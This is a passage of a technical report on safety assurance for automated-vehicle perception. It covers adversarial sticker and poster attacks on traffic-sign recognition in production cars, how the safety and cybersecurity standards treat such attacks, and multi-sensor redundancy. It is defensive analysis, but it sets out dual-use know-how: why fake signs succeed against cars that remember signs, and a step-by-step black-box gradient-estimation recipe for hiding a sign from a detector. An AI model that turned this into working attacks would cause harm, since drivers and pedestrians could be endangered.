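A developer could measure how much an artificial fog model leaves out by photographing a street in clear air and in fog, then finding the artificial fog that best matches the real one. A certificate would have to cover the remaining difference as well as the artificial fog. Median smoothing with an L2 limit of 0.36 lets pixels change by an average of only a tenth of a brightness level, and two photographs of an unchanged street would normally differ by more than that from sensor noise alone. Covering a larger set of image changes would help, but it makes the bounds looser and the calculations longer.

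The certified answer must also be correct, because proving that a wrong answer is stable does nothing for safety. A detector that never outputs a box is perfectly robust, since no change to the image affects its output. Paterson and colleagues found that two of their classifiers gave a solid haze-coloured image the same speed-limit label. These classifiers therefore labelled signs with that limit correctly even in thick haze, which made those signs seem almost immune to it. One of the two small classifiers in the proofs also mislabelled about 18% of ordinary signs.

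Certified recall avoids this problem by counting only objects that the detector finds correctly throughout the set. To calculate it, testers need the true boxes, which they have for test images but not on the road. A certificate calculated while driving can therefore show that small changes wouldn't alter the detector's output, but not that the output is right. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the certificate may only confirm that it would also miss the pedestrian in slightly different images.

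Even with a proof for every test image, a tester still needs statistics to extend the result to new images. To show that at most one stop sign in 10,000 lacks the guarantee, the tester would have to certify a correct detection for every sign in the 30,000-sign test described earlier. Xiang and colleagues report a certified recall of 18% for patches on the object. At that rate, the test would probably fail on the first sign.

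## Attacks on sign recognition in production cars

The patch certificates assume an attacker who puts a printed pattern on or near an object. Researchers have made such patterns for traffic signs since 2017, mostly to fool models running on their own computers. When one team tested the best-known patterns for hiding signs against several production cars, most failed completely, but two worked every time.

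### From research models to cars

At first it was unclear whether a printed pattern could fool a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, found that existing patterns did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They suspected that each pattern worked only over a small range of distances, so a car would misread the sign only briefly. Five months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, three of the four researchers (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns, some on physical objects, that fooled two standard detectors. *Rogue Signs* (2018) reported the opposite error, in which a research model took altered logos and blank signs for real traffic signs.

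In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a car past altered signs and fooled its production sign recognition system. In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that stickers made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph. Both cars then sped up by 50 mph, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. Each experiment used a single car or camera system, so the results did not show whether other cars had the same weakness.

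### Four cars and 30 combinations

In 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four car models from leading US brands, which they call C1 to C4. To protect the makers, they list five models without revealing which one they did not test. They estimate that the tested systems made up at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

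Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding signs. They chose the only three published attacks that had already hidden a physical sign from a detector whose inner workings the attacker did not know. Such an attacker develops the pattern on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. The team developed each pattern on two common detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and applied the attacks to stop signs and 25 mph signs. With four cars, this gave 48 possible combinations. They tested 30, presumably because not every car recognises both signs.

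The tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons. The team drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph, three times for each combination, and watched the dashboard. If the car displayed the sign correctly, the attack had failed.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded in all three runs of the other two, which both involved C2's stop-sign function. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of those papers had reported success on a commercial car, but that success did not generally carry over to the four cars.

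Three runs give little information about any single combination. At 95% confidence, an attack that fails three times out of three could have a success rate of up to 63%, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. The 84 failed runs together are much better evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars, at least in bright sunlight and at walking pace.

### A memory for signs

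To find out why the attacks did so much worse on cars, Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, covered the sign and waited for a minute. The car still had the sign in memory. They call this spatial memorisation. The car stores the type and position of a sign it has detected until the sign no longer matters, for example because the car has driven past. C2, C3 and C4 do this, but C1 does not.

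This memory lasts far longer than that of a typical tracker, which may keep an object through a frame or two without a detection. A long memory makes sense for signs because, unlike pedestrians, they don't move, so a stop sign hidden behind a truck is still there. But a false sign also stays in memory, whether it comes from an attacker or from an advertising board that the detector has misread.

Memory alone cannot explain which attacks worked, because every attack failed on C1, which has no memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which has one. Many patterns probably fail because they exploit peculiarities of the model on which the attacker developed them. In a later comparison by Ma and colleagues, described below, a false stop sign from one of the three attack papers fooled the detector it was made for in 98.6% of simulated images, but its success rate on seven other detectors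 ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Most studies of attacks report the share of video frames in which the attack works. For a car that remembers signs, this can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues give an example with two stretches of road before the sign. An attack never works in the first stretch and always works in the second:

| | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
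|---|---|---|
| Success in the far stretch | 0% | 0% |
| Success in the near stretch | 100% | 100% |
| Average success per frame | 50% | 50% |
| Success against a car with memory | 0% | 100% |

The car detects a real sign from far away and stores it, so hiding the sign later has no effect. It doesn't detect a false sign until it is closer, but it then stores that sign too. A false sign therefore needs to work only once, whereas an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could store it.

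The system-level measure that Wang and colleagues propose generalises this example. They divide the approach into *m* stretches, each as long as the distance the car travels in the shortest time it needs to store a sign. If the attack works in a share f₁ of the frames in the first stretch, f₂ in the second and so on, and the stretches are independent, then:

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

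a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time, and one that creates a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time. The frame-based measure gives 50% for both. It can also overstate the importance of an improved attack. Raising the success rate in each stretch from 30% to 50% raises the frame-based rate by 20 percentage points, but raises the chance of hiding the sign only from 0.2% to 3.1%.

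Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller. In the extreme case, a pattern works throughout half of all approaches and not at all in the other half, and both kinds of attack succeed 50% of the time. The direction of the gap, however, does not depend on independence. The chance of hiding a sign can never exceed the lowest success rate among the stretches, and the chance of faking one can never be below the highest. The average over the stretches can therefore overstate the success of hiding and understate that of faking, but never the reverse.

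The formula also suggests that testing at 5 mph made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose that a sign is readable from 30 metres, the car needs 0.2 seconds to store it, and a hiding attack works 90% of the time in each 0.2-second stretch. At 5 mph there are 67 stretches, and the attack hides the sign in all of them on about one approach in 1,200. At 30 mph there are 11, and the attack succeeds on 31% of approaches. Frames taken 45 centimetres apart look almost the same, so the real difference would be smaller, but a faster car still has fewer chances to detect the sign. Tests at normal road speeds would show how large the effect is.

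### Two lessons from one average

Wang and colleagues used their new measure to recalculate the results of earlier hiding attacks on research models. The success rate fell from about 56% to about 7% for attackers who know the model completely, and was about 13% for patterns transferred to an unfamiliar model. The better-informed attackers oddly do worse, probably because the two figures cover different attacks.

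The 13% is a fairer comparison for the cars' 6.67% than the original 51.6%. At a 13% success rate, about four of the 30 combinations should have succeeded, and a result of two could easily arise by chance. Much of the apparent gap between research models and production cars may therefore come from measuring success per approach instead of per frame. This could be true even of C1, because if a brief display of the sign was enough to count as a failed attack, the test required the attack to work at every moment, whether or not the car had a memory.

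Tests of the model alone can greatly overstate the danger that hiding attacks pose to the vehicle. If an attack hides signs in half of all frames, the car may still miss far fewer than half of the attacked signs.

C2's stop-sign function is more vulnerable than the low average suggests. Three attacks developed on two detectors give at most six versions of the stop sign, so at least a third of those tried on this function worked every time. Every C2 with the same software presumably has the same weakness. The 6.67% average would apply to an attacker who picks a pattern, a sign and a car at random, but a real attacker can buy or rent a car, find out what works on it, and use only that. A safety case should therefore report the worst result for each function of each car, with the number of runs, and should not average over functions.

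Public accounts have tended to emphasise only the cars' vulnerability. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, without mentioning the 28 combinations that failed. In it, Wang says the cars' memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. At that point, this claim rested mainly on the analysis of memory, because all 30 combinations were attempts to hide a real sign.

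Many researchers still measure success on models alone. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports success rates above 80% for a new attack on digital images. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a defence on a real speed-limit sign with printed bars attached. Four networks, tested at four distances of up to 4.6 metres, read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases with the defence and in 6 without it. A car at 30 mph covers 4.6 metres in a third of a second, so the test is weak evidence of whether a car would recognise the sign in time.

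### False signs on two production cars

The prediction that false signs are easier has since been tested on real cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to produce posters that a detector classifies as a sign but most people do not. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each scenario, with the poster either ahead or to one side. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. In 97% of runs, a passenger saw the display show a 5 km/h limit or, on one of the cars, a "children crossing" sign.

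This result fits the analysis, but it is not an independent replication, because two researchers worked on both studies. It also does not isolate the effect of memory. The posters also fooled research models in most frames, so they might have fooled a car without a memory too. The tests covered two cars and two kinds of sign on a sunny afternoon.

Memory should matter more at night. In night-time videos, a research detector mistook the false stop sign for a real one in only 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would make the attack certain to succeed, and the formula gives a 96% chance of success over five such stretches. They did not report a night test on a production car.

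Both studies counted an attack on a car as successful if the display changed, which does not show that the car would brake. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their false stop sign caused a needless stop in all ten runs and earlier false signs caused none. The simulated car recognised one of the earlier signs only at short range, too late to react. The false-sign formula counts such a late detection as a success, so it can overstate how often the vehicle behaves dangerously.

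The available defences involved a severe trade-off between blocking the attack and detecting genuine signs. One filter reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. SMIRK's autoencoder had a milder form of the same problem, because it rejected road workers along with traffic cones.

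### How the makers responded

Wang and colleagues informed the companies concerned but did not name the cars, so the public can't check whether the maker of C2 has fixed its stop-sign function. The fullest public response concerns McAfee's stickers. Mobileye told Gizmodo that it did not consider such stickers an adversarial attack because they "can confuse a human eye". It added that automated vehicles will also have other sources, such as maps, to check camera readings against. MIT Technology Review reports that Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Newer Mobileye cameras resisted the same stickers in preliminary tests.

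Mobileye has a point if a person would also read the sign as a genuine 85, because the problem is then vandalism rather than the detector. This defence does not cover the posters. In a survey by Ma and colleagues, only 21% of participants took them for the real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. It also does not cover attacks with infrared light, which many car cameras record but people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues describe such an attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026) and say they informed Mobileye, Mercedes and Tesla, among others.

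Zimmer and colleagues also question how much maps help. Maps are often missing or outdated for new roads and construction zones, where a car most needs to read temporary signs. They expect a car that sees a 20 km/h sign on an 80 km/h road to brake even if it has a good map. This is plausible, because obeying the lower limit normally seems cautious, but it is their argument, not a test result.

### Why not just remove the sign?

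A vandal who wants cars to drive through a junction can knock over the stop sign or put a bag over it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that this is easier than designing a pattern to fool the detector, works in any light and from any angle, and always succeeds. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so designers of automated vehicles have to make the car safe without the sign even if nobody attacks the signs.

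For hidden signs, this objection is largely right, and the results on the four cars strengthen it, because the published patterns worked on only one function of one car, whereas a bag over the sign works on every car. For a driver-assistance feature, removing the sign is arguably worse than altering it, because an attentive driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it. In an automated vehicle without an attentive driver, the two have much the same effect. If one stop sign in 2,000 is missing or covered at any given time, a detector that misses one in 10,000 of the others adds only a fifth as many unseen signs. In that case, the vehicle's behaviour at junctions without a visible sign matters more than improving the detector further.

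The objection is much weaker for false signs. A vandal could put up a stolen stop sign that would fool every car, but other drivers would see it too. The driver behind would have some warning that the car ahead might stop, and someone would probably report the sign. A poster that only the car detects as a sign gives the driver behind no such warning. The attacker also does not have to touch a real sign, so inspecting the existing signs would not reveal the attack.

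Cars encounter false signs even without an attacker, such as the road signs printed on T-shirts that *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* mentions. A developer can test how the car reacts to a collection of shirts and advertisements, but this doesn't cover images designed to be misread. To test hidden signs, the developer can cover a real sign, which stands in for any pattern an attacker might use to hide it, and check that the car still crosses the junction safely. The developer can't test false signs this way because nobody can list all the images that a detector would take for a stop sign. Instead, the developer has to search for such images on the production car and record both what the car displays and whether it brakes.

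## One attacked sign followed through the standards

Suppose an automated vehicle passes two stop signs. The sun has faded one to pale pink. Someone has put printed stickers on the other, after searching for a pattern that makes this vehicle's detector miss the sign. A person can still read both signs, but the detector reports neither, and the vehicle drives through both junctions without stopping. The danger to crossing traffic is the same, but the standards treat the two signs differently.

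Besides the ISO standards, two documents are relevant. UN Regulation No. 155 contains the cybersecurity rules for type-approval, and UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without supervision.

| Document | Faded sign | Stickered sign | Analysis | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Not a fault | Not a fault | Rating of the hazard, the same for both signs | Fault tests, without altered signs |
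| ISO 21448 | In scope | Unclear, but out of scope if it is a cybersecurity threat | Triggering conditions and remaining risk | Known conditions, plus exploration for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | In scope | Scope does not mention attacks | Causes of insufficient outputs | Tests against the project's own requirements |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 | Out of scope | In scope if the manufacturer lists it as a threat | Impact and feasibility of the attack | Tests of the security measures |
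| UL 4600 | In scope | In scope as a physical attack | Argument in the safety case | Evidence that the developer chooses |

### Neither sign is a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and nothing has malfunctioned here. The computer applied the correct weights to the image and calculated a low score. ISO 21448 states in its introduction that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it.

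Analysts using ISO 26262 would still rate the hazard that the vehicle fails to stop at a stop sign. They might choose the highest classes for severity (S3), exposure (E4) and, because there is no attentive driver, controllability (C3). These add up to 10, which means ASIL D. Exposure here is how often the vehicle approaches a junction with a stop sign, so the rating is the same whether signs are clean, faded or stickered. To meet ASIL D, engineers may, for example, corrupt the computer's memory to check that the system notices. Neither the rating nor such tests require a picture of a damaged sign.

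### When a sticker becomes a cybersecurity threat

ISO 21448 covers the faded sign. An ISO table that assigns causes of hazardous events to standards lists insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448, along with effects of the vehicle's surroundings, such as weather and "passive infrastructure". The developers would treat fading, like fog, as a possible triggering condition. They would have to test the detector on faded signs and estimate the remaining risk.

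It is harder to tell which standard covers the stickered sign. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, report that it "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks", so they don't discuss security in SMIRK's safety case. The published version has a narrower exclusion, which covers "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The table assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. Reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users remains in scope.

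ISO 21448 applies to the stickers if they are a change to passive infrastructure, like mud or graffiti, but not if the detector's weakness to this pattern is a security vulnerability. Someone who sprays paint on a sign for fun creates a triggering condition, but spraying the same paint to fool cars arguably creates a cybersecurity threat. The camera records the same pixels in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from the image which standard applies.

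Developers could avoid the question by testing ordinary stickers and graffiti under ISO 21448. Such tests would be useful, but a sample of ordinary stickers would include the attacker's pattern only by chance.

It is unclear whether ISO/PAS 8800 covers the attacked sign. According to ISO, the specification addresses the risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. A missed sign is an insufficient output whatever the cause, so read literally, the specification covers both signs. But it leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, mainly ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and neither clearly requires considering an attacker. The detailed table of contents of ISO's draft has headings for robust learning and for data unlike the training data, but none for attacks.

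Hawkins's example has no requirement about stickers designed to fool the detector. Developers could still add one, but an assessor would find it hard to show that they had to.

### A road sign is not a vehicle component

The cybersecurity documents have the opposite gap, because they don't cover the faded sign, which nobody attacked. For the stickered sign, ISO/SAE 21434 offers a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises. Analysts identify what needs protection, describe threats to it, rate the possible damage, work out how an attacker could cause it, rate how feasible that is, and decide what to do about the risk. Because the sign belongs to the road authority, the analysts would name something in the vehicle as the asset to protect, such as the correctness of the detector's output.

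*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, makes a risk assessment a legal condition for type-approval. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign is not such a threat, because it affects the camera only through ordinary light.

The regulation's list of threats weakens that argument. It includes interfering with sensors and manipulating the information they collect. Its example is a magnet that misleads a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet acts through the physical quantity the sensor is built to measure, much as a sticker acts on a camera.

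The listed countermeasures, however, do not fit the sticker attack. The one for the magnet is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and the one for sensor interference is to secure systems that have remote access. Neither stops a stranger from tampering with a public road sign. The regulation also requires vehicles to verify that the messages they receive are authentic, but they have no way to authenticate a painted metal sign. A more useful suggestion, listed under data manipulation, is to compare information from different sources.

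If no listed countermeasure works, the manufacturer must find another appropriate one. The manufacturer must also assess "any other relevant risk" beyond the list. The regulation can therefore cover the stickered sign, but in practice this depends on whether the manufacturer includes it in the risk assessment.

The manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of its security measures before approval. The authority checks a sample, focusing on risks that the assessment rates as high. The regulation doesn't specify how many sticker patterns to try or how long to search for them, and neither does ISO/SAE 21434. The British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, in its *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), calls the standard's requirements for verification and validation "very high-level". A planned technical report will add guidance but no requirements.

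The regulation is stronger after approval. The manufacturer must monitor new attacks, keep the risk assessment current, and report at least once a year on whether its countermeasures still work. These duties suit attacks on detectors, because somebody may publish a new attack pattern long after the release tests.

### Physical attacks in UL 4600

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the stickered sign most clearly. It leaves most information security details to a separate security plan, but includes foreseeable misuse, abuse and "physical attacks". Its example of a physical attack is damage to a sensor, but a sticker is also physical and doesn't require breaking into a computer. Pavlitska and colleagues add that the standard explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge of neural networks.

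Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics that developers should consider where relevant. The developers would have to argue in the safety case that the vehicle remains acceptably safe when it misses a faded or altered sign. They choose the evidence themselves, so UL 4600 prompts developers to consider the stickered sign without setting a test for it.

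The standard assumes that no human supervises the driving, so a driver-assistance feature is outside its main scope, even if it uses the same detector. Most of the cars in the attack experiments described earlier had only driver-assistance features.

### What changes when somebody searches

The usual tests for natural failures rely on assumptions that are reasonable for faded signs but fail for attacks. One is that each condition has a natural frequency. A team can inspect a few thousand signs to estimate how many have faded. It could also count stickered signs, but that count would be a poor guide to next year's, which depends on what people decide to do.

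Developers also assume that a list of factors covers the ODD. Hawkins's list includes how much of the sign is obscured, with levels of 0%, 10% and 50%. Suppose a sign fills 100 by 100 pixels and stickers cover 5% of it. Each of those 500 pixels has three colour values, and each value has 256 levels, so the stickers could have 256¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰⁰, different patterns. All of these patterns would fall between 0% and 10% on the list, and so would a few leaves on the sign.

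With so many patterns, testers have to assume that similar images give similar results. If the detector finds a sign with 10% of its area hidden behind leaves, they expect it to find the sign with 5% hidden. This assumption is usually sensible for leaves, but a detector can miss a sign with one arrangement of coloured pixels and find it with a nearly identical one, so success at 10% does not rule out failure at 5%.

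Finally, the statistics are valid only if nobody is looking for the failing input. Suppose that one sticker pattern in a billion hides the sign. A tester who tries 30,000 random patterns has a 0.003% chance of finding one that works. If none works, the tester can correctly state, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one random pattern in 10,000 hides the sign. That bound does not protect against an attacker, who needs only one working pattern and does not choose patterns at random.

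### Average risk and worst case

Let m(x) be 1 if the detector misses the sign in situation x, and 0 otherwise. P(x) is how often that situation occurs, and S is the set of changes that an attacker can make. The two kinds of risk are:

expected risk = sum of P(x) × m(x) over all situations

worst-case risk = largest m(x) for any x in S

A rare failure adds little to expected risk. If one stop sign in 200 is badly faded and the detector misses one in 100 of those, fading adds one miss per 20,000 signs. Worst-case risk does not depend on how often a failure occurs. It is 1 if any pattern in S hides the sign from the detector, even one that has never appeared on a road.

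An obvious way to combine the two is to treat attacks as another driving condition:

total miss rate = (1 − a) × n + a × s

Here n is the miss rate for unattacked signs, a is the share of signs that have been attacked, and s is the share of attacked signs that the detector misses. If n is one in 20,000, the attack always works (s = 1), and the limit is one miss in 10,000, a must stay below about one in 20,000.

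The formula is correct, but nobody can supply a reliable value for a. It may be zero for years and then jump when someone posts a printable pattern online. It also depends on s, because attackers prefer cars on which their patterns work. If the developers retrain the detector to resist one pattern, attackers can look for another. Retraining doesn't change how often sunlight fades signs, so the frequency of faded signs is a much steadier basis for a safety case.

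A worst case over single images is too pessimistic, however, because an attacker doesn't control everything. The attacker chooses the pattern, but the light, the weather and the vehicle's speed vary from one approach to the next. A more realistic measure is the average miss rate over these conditions for the attacker's best pattern:

attack risk = largest value, over all patterns k in S, of the sum of P(x) × m(x, k)

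Testers can estimate the average for any one pattern by driving past it repeatedly, but they can't know whether they have found the best pattern. Their result is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on what an attacker could achieve. A safety case needs an upper bound on the miss rate, which a test on natural signs can give. For attacks, developers need a proof that covers the whole set, and the patch defence described earlier certified only 18% of objects with a patch on them.

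The result also depends on how large S is. If S includes a bag over the sign, every camera-based detector fails. A useful test therefore needs a threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, provides terms for describing one in a taxonomy that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Rating effort instead of frequency

Cybersecurity engineers avoid the missing frequency by asking how hard an attack is. In a TARA, they take the safety impact from the severity classes of ISO 26262, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes. They then rate feasibility on four levels, from very low to high, and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a way of rating feasibility. One of its examples adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. For the stickered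 sign, the inputs might look like this:

| Factor | Developing the pattern | Reusing a published pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Weeks or months | An hour |
| Specialist expertise | Machine learning | None |
| Knowledge of the component | How the detector responds to images | Which car the pattern fools |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited with one's own car, then a minute at the sign | A minute at the sign |
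| Equipment | A car or its camera, and a computer | A printer |

This is better than guessing how many attacks will occur, because experts can discuss each factor and point to evidence. It also shows why the rating can change quickly, since every entry in the first column becomes irrelevant to the next attacker once someone publishes a pattern.

A change in one factor alone can raise an attack's risk value. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), removing the need for knowledge of the system lowered an attack's score from 21 to 8 and raised its feasibility by two levels, to high. In the example matrix that *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also uses, this raises the risk value from 3 to 5 for the most severe impact.

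Another example in the standard rates an attack's feasibility only by how close the attacker has to get, with more remote attacks rated as more feasible. Analysts who class a sticker as a physical attack would therefore give it the lowest feasibility rating, even though the attacker never has to touch a vehicle and one sticker can affect every passing car with the same detector.

If several attacks lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the feasibility rating of the easiest one. Suppose analysts define the threat as "someone prevents the vehicle from seeing a stop sign". Putting a bag over the sign is easy, so the feasibility rating is high, and making the detector more resistant to stickers does not lower it. Analysts who want the rating to reflect the detector's resistance to stickers therefore have to define the sticker attack as a separate threat.

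### Probing a detector at home

The five factors suit attacks in which the target is hard to access, but someone who wants to fool a detector can buy the same car, or only its camera, and experiment in a garage. The attacker could put a screen in front of the camera, as engineers do on test rigs, and show it a new pattern every two seconds, or 43,200 a day, without any risk of being seen near a road sign.

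The attacker doesn't need the detector's weights either. Gao, in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, assumes an attacker who sees only the detector's output, including its labels and confidence scores. The program adds a small amount h to some pixels near the sign and observes the new score. It converts each score to L = ln(score / (1 − score)) and calculates:

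G = (new L − old L) / h

new image = old image − ε × G

Here ε sets the size of each step. If adding 0.01 to the pixels lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.79, L falls from 1.39 to 1.32 and G is about −6. The program then brightens those pixels further to lower the score more, and repeats this until the detector misses or mislabels the sign.

Gao applied the method to digital images and a research detector, so the results show how little an attacker needs to know, but not that a printed version would fool a moving car. A production car is also harder to probe, because its display shows only whether the car detected a sign, without a score. The attacker can try to read more from the car's internal messages, or develop the pattern on a different model and hope it transfers.

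Such transfers are difficult to predict. In the earlier tests on four production cars, the patterns worked every time on one car's stop-sign function and failed on everything else. The attacker would have needed almost the same time, expertise and equipment for each car, so the five factors would have produced similar ratings. The analysts could have found the vulnerable function only by testing it. The testing rule in UN Regulation No. 155 is therefore partly circular, because authorities focus their tests on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high, but for a learned detector the manufacturer may need the test to rate the risk correctly.

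### One analysis for safety and security

The faded and stickered signs lead to the same missed detection, so analysts could examine them together. In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues proposed a way to do this. They start with one description of the system, which in this case is a camera-based perception module in a vehicle that drives itself at least part of the time. They then run the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 side by side, and compare the resulting safety and security goals.

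They apply this to five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. In their scheme, the faded sign is mainly a generalisation problem and the stickered sign a robustness problem. They conclude that safety and security are most closely linked for robustness, because the same sensitivity to small changes can cause accidental failures and help an attacker.

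The security half of the analysis includes these ratings:

| Threat | Feasibility and reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| An object unlike the training data makes the network fail | Medium, a rare input | High |
| Someone places a crafted object in the scene | Medium, needs physical access | High |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium, needs physical proximity | High |
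| Someone adds manipulated images to the training data | High, easy to do | High |

The reason in the first row confuses the two kinds of risk. An object's rarity on ordinary roads does not make it hard for an attacker to put one there. The last row is also questionable, because a carmaker that collects and checks its own images may be harder to attack through those images than with a sticker, which requires no access to the company's data.

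The safety half of the analysis has a similar problem. Pavlitska and colleagues rate crafted adversarial inputs as hazards under ISO 26262, which requires an exposure class. An analyst can rate exposure to the driving situation more easily than the frequency of attacks, which is not easy to rate.

The paper acknowledges that its risk levels rest on the authors' own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The individual ratings are therefore weak evidence, and they don't set pass criteria for tests. The workflow is still useful because a team that lists the missed stop sign once, with fading and stickers as two possible causes, is less likely to leave the stickers to a security team that considers road signs outside its responsibility.

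### Should adversarial tests decide a release?

Some researchers want resistance to attacks to be a condition of release. Gao finds that UN Regulation No. 155, ISO/SAE 21434 and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles do not deal adequately with attacks on perception, and calls for stricter safety standards. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* similarly criticises Regulation No. 155 and ISO 26262. It proposes 50 technical requirements and tries three of them in an audit of a traffic-sign recogniser. The main argument for requiring resistance is that vulnerability to a published pattern that works on every car of a model is a foreseeable defect. An authority that never asks for a search for such patterns may approve the car without knowing about the defect.

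Others would leave attacks to security teams, who can monitor new patterns and update the software. A detector that passes today's attacks may fail next month's, so a pass at release soon loses its value. Altering a sign is also usually a crime, and manufacturers do not have to make cars safe against every crime. Strict requirements could also make natural failures more common. If developers respond by making the detector reject anything that looks unusual, it may resist more stickers but miss more faded signs, as SMIRK's filter missed road workers.

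More modestly, engineers can use adversarial testing to look for natural failures. If an attack shows that a few marks on a stop sign's white border can hide the sign from the detector, testers can photograph signs with chipped or dirty borders. This fits the search for unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448, and nobody has to decide whether a sticker is a cybersecurity threat. However, many adversarial patterns have no natural counterpart, so engineers still have to check which weaknesses matter on ordinary roads.

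No manufacturer could show that a current detector withstands every possible sticker, so requiring this for release would be unworkable. The authority could feasibly require a search for failures instead. It could specify the size of the stickers, the attacker's access to the car and the number of attempts, and the manufacturer would report the most successful pattern for each function. The pass criterion should then be based on the vehicle's behaviour, such as whether it still crosses the junction safely.

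The case for a mandatory search is stronger for false signs than for hidden ones, because testers can largely imitate a hidden sign by covering a real one.

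## Whether several sensors can stand in for a certified detector

No test or proof described so far could show that a single detector almost never misses a pedestrian. Many developers therefore rely on several sensors. For example, fog that hides a person from a camera barely weakens a radar echo. If the vehicle is in danger only when all its sensors fail together, each detector can be much less reliable than the vehicle as a whole, and testers can check each one with far less driving. Mobileye, which made the camera that McAfee's stickers fooled, has based the design of its automated vehicles on this argument.

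### The argument for separate channels

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) want automated vehicles to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident in a million hours. Testing this directly would take at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. They instead propose three subsystems, each with its own technology and engineering, that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous.

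The vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong together. Let *p* be the probability that a subsystem misses a danger in a given hour, and suppose it reports a false danger equally often. If errors are independent, a given pair makes the same type of error with probability *p*². There are three pairs and two types of error, so the total probability is at most 6*p*². To keep this below one in a billion, each subsystem may make each type of error at most about once in 77,000 hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 error-free hours, which is feasible.

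The full formula is 6*cp*², where *c* is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect a small *c*, but no measurements.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) applies the idea to two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. In the usual design, software fuses all the sensor data into one model of the surroundings, so mud on a camera lens can spoil the whole model. Weast, who worked at Intel, wants each channel to be able to drive the car alone. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hours.

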